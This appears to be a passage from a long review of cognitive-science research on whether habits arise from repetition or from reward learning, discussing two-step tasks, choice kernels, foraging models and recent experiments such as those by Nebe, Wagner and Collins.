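If cached values cause people to ignore devaluation, the people who rely most on cached values should ignore it most. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested this in two online experiments.

In the first, 90 people played two versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so collecting more of those coins would earn them nothing. They then had ten chances to respond for each kind, without seeing the results. A person who stopped responding for the worthless coins and always responded for the others scored 10, and one who responded equally for both scored 0.

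People who planned more during training scored higher, by 1.26 points per standard deviation of planning (p = 0.004). The corresponding figure for model-free learning was 0.18 points (p = 0.67), whereas the theory predicts a negative number. With a standard error of 0.43, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.7 and 1.0, so the result is evidence against a large negative effect but doesn't rule out one about half the size of the planning effect.

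The second experiment, with 95 people, tested the choice between symbols directly. For the last 50 training trials, one kind of coin was available 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, which gave people a preference for the first. The experimenters then made that coin worthless. Planning again predicted who would switch (p = 0.0002), but model-free learning did not (p = 0.70). In the regression, the planning effect averaged 0.24 and rose by 0.15 with each standard deviation of sensitivity to devaluation. The effect of reward, which measures model-free learning, averaged 1.06 and fell by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.08.

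Gillan and colleagues consider several explanations. Everyone may form habits by default, and people may differ only in their ability to override them. Planning and model-free learning may be two ends of one scale, which the planning score measures better. Or model-free learning may be unrelated to habits.

The results do not favour the repetition account either. In the first experiment, perseveration, the tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward, did not predict how people responded to devaluation. In the second, people who perseverated more were more sensitive to devaluation. But a tendency to repeat the last choice may be a poor measure of habit, and 200 trials may not have been enough to form a habit.

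### Misunderstood instructions

Players can also look model-free because they plan with the wrong model. Suppose a player believes that the first symbol itself affects the chance of winning. If this player chooses A, lands on the less likely screen and wins, they will sensibly choose A again, as a model-free learner would.

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) used stories to make the task clearer and give a reason for its rare transitions. 21 people played a game about magic carpets, and 24 played one about spaceships. In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, they report that people given more detailed instructions like these mainly planned and showed little or no model-free influence. They also show that simulated planners with a mistaken model of the task can look like a mixture of planners and model-free learners,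 and present evidence that many real participants misunderstand the task.

The groups were small, so a weak model-free influence could have gone unnoticed. A later analysis, *Active inference and the two-step task*, confirmed that winning had comparatively little effect in these two groups, but it used the same data.

Memory load, as well as instructions, can affect how people do the task. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sometimes had to remember two numbers while they played. On those trials, signs of planning almost disappeared and people relied strongly on the model-free strategy. The two-system theory predicts this, although people with less attention to spare might instead have been planning with a cruder model.

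### Learning values that don't matter

In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence for automatic learning from reward. In four experiments, people learned about features that they knew did not affect their winnings.

In the first, 504 people chose between two of four colours on each trial. Only the colour affected the chance of a reward, and the computer put each colour on the left or right at random. The instructions explained this, and everyone had to pass a quiz before starting. Half the participants also got a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves, which the wind blows to one side or the other.

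The researchers looked at trials where neither of the previous two colours was offered, so the last reward gave no reason to prefer either option.

| Experiment | Irrelevant feature | Repeated it after a reward | Repeated it after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain instructions (250 people) | Side | 48% | 43% |
| 1, with a story (254 people) | Side | 47% | 44% |
| 3 (195 people) | Colour | 61% | 47% |
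| 4A (129 people) | Side | 50% | 44% |
| 4B (190 people) | Colour | 60% | 48% |

In the second experiment, 158 people played 600 trials over three days, and the effect grew. The fourth experiment removed the chosen side or colour from the screen before the reward appeared, which makes it unlikely that people simply associated the reward with what they saw next to it. Across the first two experiments, people who relied more on the irrelevant side chose the better colour less often and earned smaller bonuses.

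Repetition cannot explain why rewards affected people's choices, and in the first experiment people tended to switch sides. Ben-Artzi and colleagues accounted for tendencies to repeat or switch in their model and still found that rewards influenced which side people chose. They found the same effect in data from 50 people who had played a two-step task with a story, so clear instructions do not seem to eliminate this kind of learning.

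They accept that some participants may still have misunderstood the task. The effect is also short-lived. In the first experiment, a reward's influence halved with each trial and was too small to measure reliably after three. This is evidence that people learn automatically from reward, but not that such learning produces lasting habits. It also doesn't show that people store action values, because an actor trained by reward would produce the same pattern.

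### Which theories do the objections reach?

Critics object that a habit should not depend on expected reward and should persist when reward is no longer expected. These objections apply to cached action values but not to an actor trained by reward. Gillan's finding could count against both kinds of learner, since either would make people repeat choices that had led to a win.

However, Gillan's finding and the criticism of the two-step task partly weaken each other. If model-free scores mostly reflect misunderstandings, their failure to predict habits is little evidence against the theory that habits are model-free. The criticism would instead remove much of the evidence that people use cached values in this task, but it would not affect the results from rats.

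None of these objections rules out a stimulus-response link that reward has strengthened. To test for such a link, researchers need to compare actions that bring equal reward but that people have performed different numbers of times, as in the tasks Nebe and colleagues designed.

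## What do choice-history terms in fitted models reveal?

Few experiments have people repeat one action more often than another while rewarding both equally. With most other data, researchers have to separate the effects of reward and repetition afterwards, by fitting a model that predicts each choice from past rewards and past choices and checking whether the past choices improve the predictions. Past choices usually do, but a habit that grows with repetition is only one possible reason.

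### Past rewards and past choices

In an early study, *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, Lau and Glimcher (2005) had two monkeys choose between two options while the size or frequency of the rewards changed without warning. Recent rewards influenced the monkeys' choices more than older ones, as models of reward learning predict. Lau and Glimcher were surprised to find that past choices also influenced later ones. Their model needed both past rewards and past choices to reproduce how the monkeys behaved while rewards were stable and how they adjusted when rewards changed.

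*Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3* gives a version of this analysis for choices between left and right:

log[P(left) / P(right)] = Σⱼ aⱼRⱼ + Σⱼ bⱼCⱼ + c

Cⱼ is 1 if the animal went left j trials ago and −1 if it went right. Rⱼ is the same, except that it is 0 if the animal got no reward. The sums run over the last ten trials, and c is a constant preference for one side. Suppose only the last trial matters, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. The animal then repeats a rewarded left choice with a probability of 82 per cent and an unrewarded one with a probability of 62 per cent.

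The equation codes a missing reward as 0, so any effect of going unrewarded appears in the choice term. For example, an animal that learns only from outcomes might return to the same side 73 per cent of the time after a reward and 27 per cent of the time after no reward. The equation fits this animal with a = 2 and b = −1, as if it tended to avoid repeating its choices.

Monkeys and rodents in such tasks have tended to switch away from their last choice. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* suggests that this short-term switching may be a response to missing rewards, but finds a slower tendency to repeat choices harder to explain by reward. Lau and Glimcher's task gave the monkeys another reason to switch because it resembled an interval schedule, on which an option becomes more likely to deliver a reward the longer an animal leaves it alone.

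### One choice back, or many

Models of reward learning usually include past choices in one of two ways. A "stickiness" term gives a bonus to the last choice only. A decaying choice kernel adds up many past choices and gives more weight to recent ones. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, use one equation for both:

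P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(Q(A) − Q(B)) − φ(C(A) − C(B))])

C is the choice trace, and φ sets how strongly it affects choice. The trace is updated in the same way as habit strength in the 2019 model, with τ as the learning rate. When τ = 1, the trace depends only on the last choice, which gives the stickiness term.

Suppose two options have equal values, φ is 2, and someone chooses A four times and then B.

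| Choices so far | Chance of A next, stickiness (τ = 1) | Chance of A next, decaying kernel (τ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 65% |
| A A | 88% | 73% |
| A A A | 88% | 79% |
| A A A A | 88% | 82% |
| A A A A B | 12% | 61% |

After the single choice of B, stickiness predicts another B, while the kernel predicts a return to A. Only the kernel grows with practice and so resembles a habit. Modellers also have to decide what the term applies to. For example, a model by the cognitive scientist Anne Collins has a separate tendency to repeat for each stimulus.

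### Optimism that looks like repetition

Many models let people learn at different rates from good and bad news. A learner that gives more weight to good news also tends to repeat its choices. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate is 0.4 when the outcome is better than expected and 0.1 when it is worse. The option's value settles around the point where the average rise equals the average fall:

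0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − Q) = 0.5 × 0.1 × Q

This gives Q = 0.8, although the option is worth only 0.5. If the learner has hardly tried another, equally good option and still values it at 0.5, it will choose the familiar one 71 per cent of the time when β = 3. With the two rates reversed, the learner's estimate for the familiar option would settle around 0.2, and it would tend to choose the other option.

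Conversely, fitting a model without a choice kernel falsely makes someone with a strong kernel look optimistic. That person will often stay with an option after a loss, and the model can reproduce this only if losses have little effect. Katahira demonstrated this problem with simulations in 2018.

Sugawara and Katahira tested for both kinds of error using simulated players. Some players had a kernel and learned equally from good and bad news, but fitting a model without a kernel to their choices gave unequal learning rates. Others had unequal learning rates and no kernel, but fitting a model with a kernel and only one learning rate gave false evidence of perseveration. A hybrid model with a kernel and separate learning rates for good and bad news recovered the true pattern in both cases.

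They then fitted these models to people's choices between pairs of symbols that won or lost points. People saw only the result of the option they chose in one version, and also saw the result of the rejected option in the other. Earlier studies of such tasks had reported a confirmation bias, in which people learn more from results that support their choice, including bad results for the rejected option. The table also includes two older datasets, one from Palminteri and colleagues and one from Niv and colleagues.

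| Data | People | Bias with no choice term | Bias with stickiness | Bias with a decaying kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, chosen result only | 143 | Towards good news (p < 0.001) | Towards good news (p = 0.03) | Not detected (p = 0.59) |
| Online, both results | 143 | Confirmation (p < 0.001) | Confirmation (p < 0.001) | Not detected (p = 0.36) |
| Palminteri, chosen result only | 20 | Towards good news (p = 0.03) | Not detected (p = 0.19) | Not detected (p = 0.88) |
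| Palminteri, both results | 20 | Confirmation (p < 0.001) | Confirmation (p < 0.001) | Confirmation, smaller (p = 0.03) |
| Niv | 16 | Towards bad news (p = 0.008) | Towards bad news (p = 0.008) | Towards bad news (p = 0.01) |

The online data are good evidence that the kernel's memory matters, since stickiness removed only part of the apparent bias. The evidence against confirmation bias is weaker in Palminteri's data. Sugawara and Katahira conclude that perseveration mainly drove those choices too, but some confirmation bias remained when people saw both results. Their model comparison was also least reliable when both results were shown. If simulated players had both a kernel and a confirmation bias, the comparison could not reliably identify the hybrid model, although the hybrid's parameter estimates were still accurate.

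Palminteri notes in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) that fitted learning rates have shown a confirmation bias across a series of quite different experiments. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found both unequal learning rates and gradual perseveration in people. The two can therefore coexist, and which one matters more seems to depend on the task. In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, for instance, some people kept choosing an avatar that rarely reacted positively to them, which the study attributes to perseveration.

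### Repetition without any effect of past choices

Both explanations so far assume that a choice or its outcome makes the next choice more similar. But choices can also resemble each other because they share a cause.

The simplest such cause is a preference for one side, which makes people repeat themselves just as favourite answers did in Thorndike's word experiments. A constant side preference in the model, like c in the equation above, accounts for a fixed preference but not for one that drifts. Suppose someone picks left 90 per cent of the time for 100 trials and right 90 per cent of the time for the next 100. Over the whole session, they have no side preference, but they repeat themselves on about 82 per cent of trials. A choice kernel would predict these choices well, because recent choices indicate which side the person currently prefers, even though no choice affects any other.

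People may also switch between ways of choosing. *Beyond reward learning deficits* (Chen, Knep and colleagues, 2025) describes choices among three options as a mixture of two hidden states, one in which people stick with an option and one in which they explore. People with early psychosis switched options more than others because they more often left the sticking state for the exploring one. With a kernel fitted to the same choices, this might look like weaker perseveration.

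Rewards can have effects that a simple value-learning model omits. In *Global reward state affects learning and activity in raphe nucleus*, four macaques were more likely to repeat a choice if it had recently been rewarded, if they had recently made it regardless of reward, and if they had recently received rewards for other choices. So part of an animal's persistence may come from how much reward it has recently received overall.

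Past choices can predict the next choice very well without directly influencing it, because they carry information about the past rewards that helped to produce them. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated players in a task with four options. In one version, their choices depended only on what they had learned from rewards, plus some randomness. Xie then trained a language model to predict the choices. Given both past choices and rewards, the model typically assigned a probability of about 68 per cent to the player's actual next choice. Given only past choices, it assigned 62 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

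### Staying until it stops being good enough

The choice rule can also be wrong. The softmax rule compares the values of all the options, so it predicts frequent switching whenever those values are about equal. In foraging models, an animal instead stays at one food source until that source's value falls below a threshold, and only then looks elsewhere.

Suppose two options each give a reward 80 per cent of the time. The softmax rule predicts that a person who knows this will choose each option half the time. A forager with a threshold of 0.4 compares that threshold with the 0.8 value of its current option and, with β = 5, stays 88 per cent of the time. This would usually count as strong perseveration, although the forager has no tendency to repeat choices merely because it made them before.

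In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in five experiments with about 800 people. The largest analysis of the two-option task covered 254 people, who each made 300 choices while the chances of reward drifted. They switched options on 20.0 per cent of trials. Simulations of the fitted foraging model switched on 20.3 per cent, and those of a standard reward-learning model on 22.7 per cent.

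Zid and colleagues compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The standard model scored 49,840. Adding a one-parameter choice-history term reduced this to 48,028, and a two-parameter version reduced it to 47,351. The foraging model scored 47,675 without any such term, almost nine-tenths of the improvement from the two-parameter version. This suggests that much of what the choice-history term captured in these data was error in the standard model's account of how people decide.

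But the foraging model did not make the kernel redundant, since the best of all the models tested was a foraging model with the two-parameter kernel. Zid and colleagues also found that, in a task with three options, people often went back to an option they had used before, which the simple foraging model doesn't predict. The kernel's remaining effect might reflect habit, or it might partly stand in for a memory of earlier options that the simple model lacks.

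### What checks and experiments can settle

Modellers often test their methods with parameter recovery. They simulate choices using known parameters, fit the model to those choices and see whether they get the same parameters back. Sugawara and Katahira found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between true and recovered values, so their method could distinguish a strong kernel from a weak one. But this test assumes that the model is right, so the results would be just as good if a researcher then fitted the kernel to the person with drifting preferences.

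Researchers can also test for unequal learning rates without choosing a particular learning model, because unequal rates make the effect of an older outcome depend on what came after it. If the rates are 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses, an old reward keeps 60 per cent of its influence on the option's value after a later win, and 90 per cent after a later loss. A kernel that simply adds to the values does not produce this interaction. Sugawara and Katahira looked for it in their online data and found no evidence of it, which supports their conclusion that the learning rates were equal.

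In some experiments, the computer occasionally makes the choice and the person only carries it out. If performing an action is enough to strengthen it, fitting a model without the kernel should produce a false optimism bias after these forced choices too. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the abstract of a four-experiment study that found the bias only for free choices. The bias was also the same whether people had to press a button or refrain from pressing it. These results are evidence against a kernel that records movements, but one that records decisions could still produce them.

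Choice-history effects do seem to depend on movements in some tasks. In *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects*, macaques made judgements about depth or motion. Their previous choices helped predict the next one when each judgement went with a particular movement, but hardly at all when the experimenters separated the two. However, only rewarded choices consistently helped, and the animals tended to switch after them, so the effect isn't a value-free tendency to repeat.

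### Letting networks find the missing parts

Researchers can only rule out alternatives they have thought of, so a newer approach lets a neural network learn the rule from the data. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* keeps the networks small enough to inspect. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, instead start with an ordinary model and replace its parts with networks one at a time.

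The 862 participants made more than 600,000 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best ordinary model combined a value for each option with a stickiness term.

| Model | Choices predicted in new people |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but networks learn the update rules | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| Updates can also depend on a memory of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
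| Unrestricted network | 68.3% |

Better update rules made almost no difference when the model's only memory was its current values and the last choice. With a richer memory, the model matched the unrestricted network. It still processed rewards and choices separately and added the results, so it kept the basic division between reward learning and choice history.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from remembering rewards, because the model's memory for choices improved at the same step. The stickiness term looked back only one trial, so an ordinary decaying choice kernel might have produced some of the gain. But one finding is clear evidence of reward memory. People were more likely to choose an option again if it gave 50 points and then 70 than if it gave 90 and then 70, as if they expected the rise to continue, even though a running average is higher in the second case.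 A choice kernel can't explain this difference, because people had chosen the same option twice in both cases.

People also stayed with one option for long runs and sometimes tried all four in succession, a combination that neither stickiness nor a simple kernel produces. The version with flexible rules but no extra memory produced only half as many of these four-option cycles as people did. Eckstein and colleagues interpret the cycles as systematic exploration, which requires people to remember which options they have just tried. Past choices therefore influence the next one directly, but they lead people to try a different option, whereas a habit would lead them to repeat the same one.

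Networks have limits as evidence too. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, and acknowledge that some of its advantage could come from differences between people. Xie's simulations show that a network can predict choices well for the wrong reasons. When Xie replaced the recorded rewards with another player's, the predictions of accurate networks often worsened much less than those of the rule that had generated the choices.

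### When is a kernel a learning mechanism?

The strongest evidence for a value-free habit mechanism would be an experiment in which people were led to choose an option more often, without it seeming more rewarding, and later became more likely to choose it. A choice kernel fitted to ordinary choices is weaker evidence. It is more convincing if it still improves predictions in a model that allows for unequal learning rates, drifting preferences, a threshold for leaving an option and a better memory for rewards. If nobody has tested these alternatives, the kernel shows only that successive choices are more alike than the rest of the model predicts. It can still be worth including, because leaving it out may distort the estimated learning rates.

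Even when past choices do affect later ones, the cause may not be a value-free habit of the kind in the 2019 model. An agent that simplifies its policy so that it uses less information would also favour its frequent choices. With a learning rate of τ = 0.3, a choice loses half its influence after about two more trials, which is far too soon to explain why a driver still turns towards an old address. A durable habit needs a much lower learning rate, so it would grow only a little during a single session.

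## What happens when experiments separate repetition from reward?

Five recent studies have tried to separate the effects of repetition and reward. Some control how often people make a choice, and others look for choices that repetition and reward would push in opposite directions.

### Equal rewards, unequal practice

Nebe and colleagues controlled how often people chose a shape by varying the shape it was paired with. Each shape always gave the same number of points. For example, two shapes gave 5 points. In each daily session, the first appeared 30 times with a 3-point shape and 10 times with a 7-point shape, and the second had these numbers reversed. A person who always took the larger reward would choose the first 30 times a day and the second 10 times, or 150 and 50 times over five days of training. Two 3-point shapes and two 7-point shapes worked in the same way.

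On the last day, the 213 participants chose between equally valuable shapes for the first time. They had 800 milliseconds to decide and did not see how many points they earned. They tended to pick the shape they had chosen more often in training, but the effect was small. An advantage of one standard deviation in past choices raised the chance of picking a shape from 50 to about 56 per cent, while an advantage of one standard deviation in points raised it to about 91 per cent. People also responded faster when they picked a well-practised shape, but they did not come to like it more.

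Nebe and colleagues had preregistered a comparison of fitted models, and its results counted against the repetition account. The choices of 159 people gave strong evidence for a model that learned only from reward, and those of 18 people for one that also had a choice kernel. This may understate the kernel's role, because the comparison wrongly favored the reward-only model in about a quarter of simulations where the combined model had generated the choices. The team then tried a version in which more weight on repetition meant less weight on reward. The choices of 211 people gave decisive evidence for this version over the reward-only model.

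This reversal is puzzling because the new version looks like a special case of the combined model, with one parameter fewer. If both models allow the same range of values, the special case cannot fit the choices any better, so it can score better only through a smaller penalty for complexity, which is worth about 7 points at most on the scale the team used. Yet for well over 100 people, the new version must have scored at least 20 points better. Perhaps the fitting procedure missed the best values for the combined model, or the two models allowed different ranges. People's preference at the test is better evidence for repetition than the modelling is.

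A more serious problem is that the well-practised shapes usually appeared beside shapes worth fewer points. The 5-point shape that people chose more often was worth on average 1 point more than the shape beside it, while the other 5-point shape was worth on average 1 point less than its neighbour. Someone who remembered which shapes were usually the better of the two would prefer the well-practised one, even if repetition had no effect. People could not have relied on relative value alone, since they also preferred shapes that gave more points, but a combination of absolute and relative value would produce the same result.

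### Repetition against relative value

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel compared the two explanations. In most of their new tasks, people learned about symbols in separate pairs, A with B and C with D. A and C were the better symbols in their pairs. People then had to choose between A and C.

| Task | People | Chose C over A | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C pay equally often, D is much worse than B | 94 | 73% | Repetition |
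| The same, but people see only the result of their choice | 49 | 63% | Repetition |
| A and C pay equally often, D is worse than B, A's pair appears more often | 49 | 29% | Repetition |
| C pays more often than A, but early results make C look bad | 30 | 50% | Repetition |
| C pays more often than A, with no misleading start | 29 | 83% | Relative value |

When both pairs appeared equally often, people tended to prefer C, although the result was not statistically significant when they saw only the outcome of their own choice. Relative value explains this preference, because C had a larger advantage over the other option in its pair, D. Repetition also explains it, because people could more easily see that C was better than D and so chose C more often in training.

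The two explanations make different predictions for the task in which A's pair appeared 50 times and C's pair only 30. C still had the larger advantage over the option it was paired with, so relative value predicts a preference for C. But people had now chosen A more often, so repetition predicts a preference for A, and 71 per cent of people preferred A.

However, the extra trials also gave people more experience of A's rewards. Suppose a person starts by valuing both symbols at 0 and learns slowly from reward, with a learning rate of 0.05. Both symbols are rewarded 70 per cent of the time, but the person's value for A reaches about 0.65 after 50 trials, while the value for C reaches only 0.55 after 30. This person would prefer A even without a habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel report that their fitted reward values did not differ between equally good symbols by the end of training, which counts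 against this explanation, but those values depend on the learning rule the researchers assumed. People might also have preferred A because they were more certain about it, since their estimates of how often a symbol was rewarded varied less for symbols they had chosen often.

In the last two tasks, C was rewarded 76 per cent of the time and A 60 per cent. Each was rewarded 20 percentage points more often than the option it was paired with, so relative value predicts no preference between them. When D was rewarded on some early trials and C was not, people chose C less often in training and later split evenly between C and A. Without this misleading start, most people preferred C. Repetition can explain the difference, but a lasting bad impression of C might also explain it.

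### Are people distorting value instead?

Psychologists had already explained such preferences with value normalisation, the idea that people store a reward relative to the other rewards available in the same context. In range normalisation, for instance, a person stores a reward r as

(r − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

Under range normalisation, the best option in every context has a stored value of 1. In two of the new tasks, people learned about two groups of three symbols, and the best symbol in each group gave about 70 points. About three-quarters of people preferred the best symbol from the group where the other symbols gave much less, whereas range normalisation predicts no preference between the two.

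Normalisation had also explained why people in an earlier experiment sometimes preferred an option that lost money to one that won it. Suppose a person learns about two pairs of options. In the first pair, one option loses ten cents a quarter of the time and the other loses ten cents three-quarters of the time, so the person usually chooses the first. In the second pair, one option wins ten cents a quarter of the time and the other wins ten cents three-quarters of the time, so the person rarely chooses the first. If the option that loses a quarter of the time later appears with the one that wins a quarter of the time, the person may choose the one that loses. When Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel reanalysed the data, they found that whenever people preferred a losing option to a winning one, they had chosen the losing option more often in training.

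Across nine new datasets and six older ones, a model that combined repetition with ordinary reward learning fitted best in 13. A relative-value model fitted better in one task, and a model in which people reward themselves for choosing the best available option fitted better in another. The results for individuals were less decisive. When A's pair appeared more often, the repetition model fitted best for 43 per cent of people and the relative-value model for 35 per cent.

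After most of the tasks, people estimated how much each option paid. Among equally good options, they gave higher estimates to the ones they had chosen more often, with a correlation of 0.43. A purely value-free habit would not change these estimates. Choosing an option may raise its perceived value, which would mean that repetition works partly through value. Alternatively, people may have chosen some options more often because they already overestimated them, in which case repetition need not have had any effect. Participants in the study by Nebe and colleagues did not come to like their frequent choices more, but people can think a shape pays well without liking it more.

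### Practice without points

If relative value produced the preference in Nebe and colleagues' rewarded task, the preference should disappear without the points. They therefore gave the same participants another task without rewards. Two figures appeared on the screen, and a blue frame then showed which one to select. In one pair, the frame marked one figure on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent, or 480 and 120 selections over the five days. In another pair, it marked each figure half the time. Feedback was the same whichever figure participants selected. At the end, participants chose freely, with half a second to decide and instructions to follow their intuition.

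Participants were slightly more likely to choose the figures they had selected more often. An advantage of one standard deviation in past selections raised the chance of choosing a figure from 50 to about 54 per cent (p = 0.039). Past selections had no reliable effect on how fast people responded or how much they liked the figures. The team had decided in advance that an effect on any one of these three measures would support their hypothesis. If the measures were independent and repetition did nothing, at least one would still reach significance about 14 per cent of the time, so the effect on choice is weak evidence, though it is in the predicted direction.

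The task also does not remove every difference in value. Nebe and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it rewarding to follow instructions. Each correct selection could be equally satisfying, but the more frequent figure was the right answer on 80 per cent of trials and its companion on 20 per cent, so people could still learn that it was usually the better one to pick. The frame also drew their attention to it four times as often. The result therefore suggests that the preference does not depend on points, but it does not rule out an effect of relative value in a broader sense.

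People may instead have guessed what the experimenters wanted, but this is less plausible because those who scored higher on a questionnaire about giving socially desirable answers were no more likely to choose the frequent figure.

Nebe and colleagues found no sign that people with a strong tendency to repeat choices in one task also had it in another, as might be expected if repetition builds habits in the same way in every task. The correlation between choice scores in their new rewarded and unrewarded tasks was −0.09. They also gave people two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task and a version of the two-step task. The team had set a correlation of 0.5 as the standard for a common process, but among the five tasks with comparable choice scores, no correlation was larger than 0.09 in either direction. Scores on the two new tasks were also almost unrelated to scores on a standard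 questionnaire about everyday habits (correlations of 0.01 and 0.02).

These low correlations could mean that habits depend on the particular action and situation, so that there is no general tendency to form them. The tasks may also measure individuals poorly. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.3, they cannot be expected to correlate above 0.3, even if they measure the same trait. Nobody knows how reliable these tasks are. A small average effect of repetition can be real even when individual scores are mostly noise.

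### Repeating a whole sequence

Most everyday habits involve several steps, and people usually perform them for a reason. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler and colleagues had 70 people steer a character around a grid of 25 squares. On each trial, they had six seconds to make four moves and collect a total as close as possible to a target. A perfect match earned 100, and each point of error reduced the reward by 2. If the target was 60 and a person collected 48, for example, the reward was 76.

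The grid also marked a default sequence of moves, and people knew its total in advance. The default was among the best sequences on 44 per cent of trials. On the rest, people had to find a better one in time. The gaps between the target and the default total were the same in both halves of the experiment. People guided only by reward should therefore have used the default equally often in each half, while a growing habit should have made them use it more often in the second.

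Use of the default rose only from 53.3 to 55.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). People did increasingly begin with at least the first move of the default, and they used slightly fewer different sequences, about 15 in the second half compared with 17 in the first. But the people who narrowed their range the most also tended to improve their rewards the most, so they may simply have learned which sequences worked.

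The case for repetition therefore depends mainly on a model that combines expected reward with a count of past choices, as the simulated agents of Schwöbel and colleagues do. Here, the choices counted are whole sequences. On a measure of prediction error where lower is better, this model scored 69,943, compared with 73,286 for a model with a fixed preference for the default and 74,302 for one with no such preference.

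The repetition model described choices best for only 27 of the 70 people. For the other 43, it made nearly the same predictions as the other models, because these people's estimated tendency to repeat was weak. Among the 27, use of the default rose over time from 46.2 to 51.6 per cent. This increase is not independent evidence, however, because the researchers selected these people by how well a repetition model described their choices.

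Fixed favourites could also explain why the repetition model did better. Legler and colleagues found that the estimated tendency to repeat depended mostly on sequences other than the default. The model with a fixed preference for the default cannot account for repetition of these other sequences. But someone might always have found certain routes easier to see or type, and so used them often throughout the experiment. A count of past choices would predict this behaviour well, just as it can pick up favourite answers in other experiments. People with a stronger tendency to repeat were slower, although the researchers had expected them to be faster. The researchers suggest that these people may have been less motivated and fell back on sequences they knew.

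Wagner and colleagues had more control over what people repeated in their key-press experiment. Targets appeared in four positions, and 60 people had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. The targets followed a hidden 12-step sequence in half of the blocks and appeared in random order in the rest. Over two days, each person went through the sequence about 280 times. Correct presses earned a reward 80 per cent of the time in two of the positions and 20 per cent in the other two, and people knew which positions were better.

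On 15 per cent of trials, two targets appeared, one in a better position than the other, and people could choose between them. In the sequence blocks, one target was always the next step of the sequence, and it was in the better position half the time. A general preference for better positions therefore cannot explain a tendency to choose the next step. The random blocks show how the same people chose when there was no sequence to follow.

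Wagner and colleagues found that people followed the sequence mainly when it suited their goal. They also fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches the boundary for one of the responses. A habit could move the starting point closer to one boundary or make the evidence build up faster. They found that the starting point shifted when the habit and the goal agreed. This fits Zhang and colleagues' race model, which gives a practised action a head start.

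It is less clear whether people in this experiment learned a series of key presses or learned where the next target would appear and looked there early. Reward could also have built a habit of following the sequence, because when only one target appeared, only its key could be rewarded. A learner that stored a separate value for each key press given the two before it would also come to favour the next press in the sequence. The reward learner that Wagner and colleagues describe stores only one value for each of the four positions, so it could not learn the sequence.

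### Making the same mistake again

Mistakes are useful for detecting value-free habits, because a person learning from reward should become less likely to repeat them, while a person learning by repetition should become more likely to. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, compared these two kinds of learning in seven datasets with 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. Participants learned which of three keys was correct for each of several pictures. The feedback was always truthful in six of the datasets. The number of pictures to learn at once varied from two to six, which changed how much people could rely on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind for a short time.

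Each picture has two wrong keys. Suppose key 2 is correct for a picture of a cow, and a learner has wrongly pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. If the learner makes another mistake, which key they press depends on how they treat the word "wrong". In the following example, every key starts at one third and the learning rate is 0.2.

| How the learner treats "wrong" | Strength of key 1 | Strength of key 3 | More likely next mistake |
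|---|---|---|---|
| As a reward of 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 | Key 3 |
| As no information | 0.33 | 0.33 | Either |
| As a reward of 1, the same as "right" | 0.66 | 0.47 | Key 1 |

For every mistake, Collins counted how often the person had already made it and how often they had made the other possible mistake for that picture. With few pictures, people mostly avoided the mistake they had made more often. This avoidance weakened as the number of pictures increased, and with six pictures it had disappeared in four of the five datasets that went up to six. In two datasets, people learning many pictures even tended to repeat their more frequent mistake late in learning. Randomness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because enough of it to produce the pattern would have made people much less accurate.

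Collins explains the pattern with two learners. The first, working memory, stores the result of a single trial perfectly but soon forgets it, and its influence falls when there are too many pictures to hold in mind. If a person can hold three pictures and working memory has a weight of 0.9 with three, its weight falls to 0.45 with six. The second learner is slower but doesn't have this limit, and it has the remaining weight in the choice.

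With six pictures, working memory still has some influence, and it steers people away from their past mistakes. To cancel this out, the slower learner has to push towards repeating those mistakes, so ignoring the word "wrong" would not be enough. Collins therefore fitted a value between 0 and 1 for how the slower learner treats "wrong". In all six datasets with truthful feedback, the best model fixed this value at 1, so that pressing a key strengthened the link between the picture and the key even when the answer was wrong.

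This learner is close to value-free but may not be entirely so. In the winning model, "wrong" can change the strength of a key more slowly than "right" does. If the two rates differ, feedback still affects how much the habit changes, but not the direction of the change. Thorndike had also concluded from his word experiments that wrong answers can grow stronger. The rule also differs from the 2019 habit update in that pressing one key leaves the strengths of the others unchanged.

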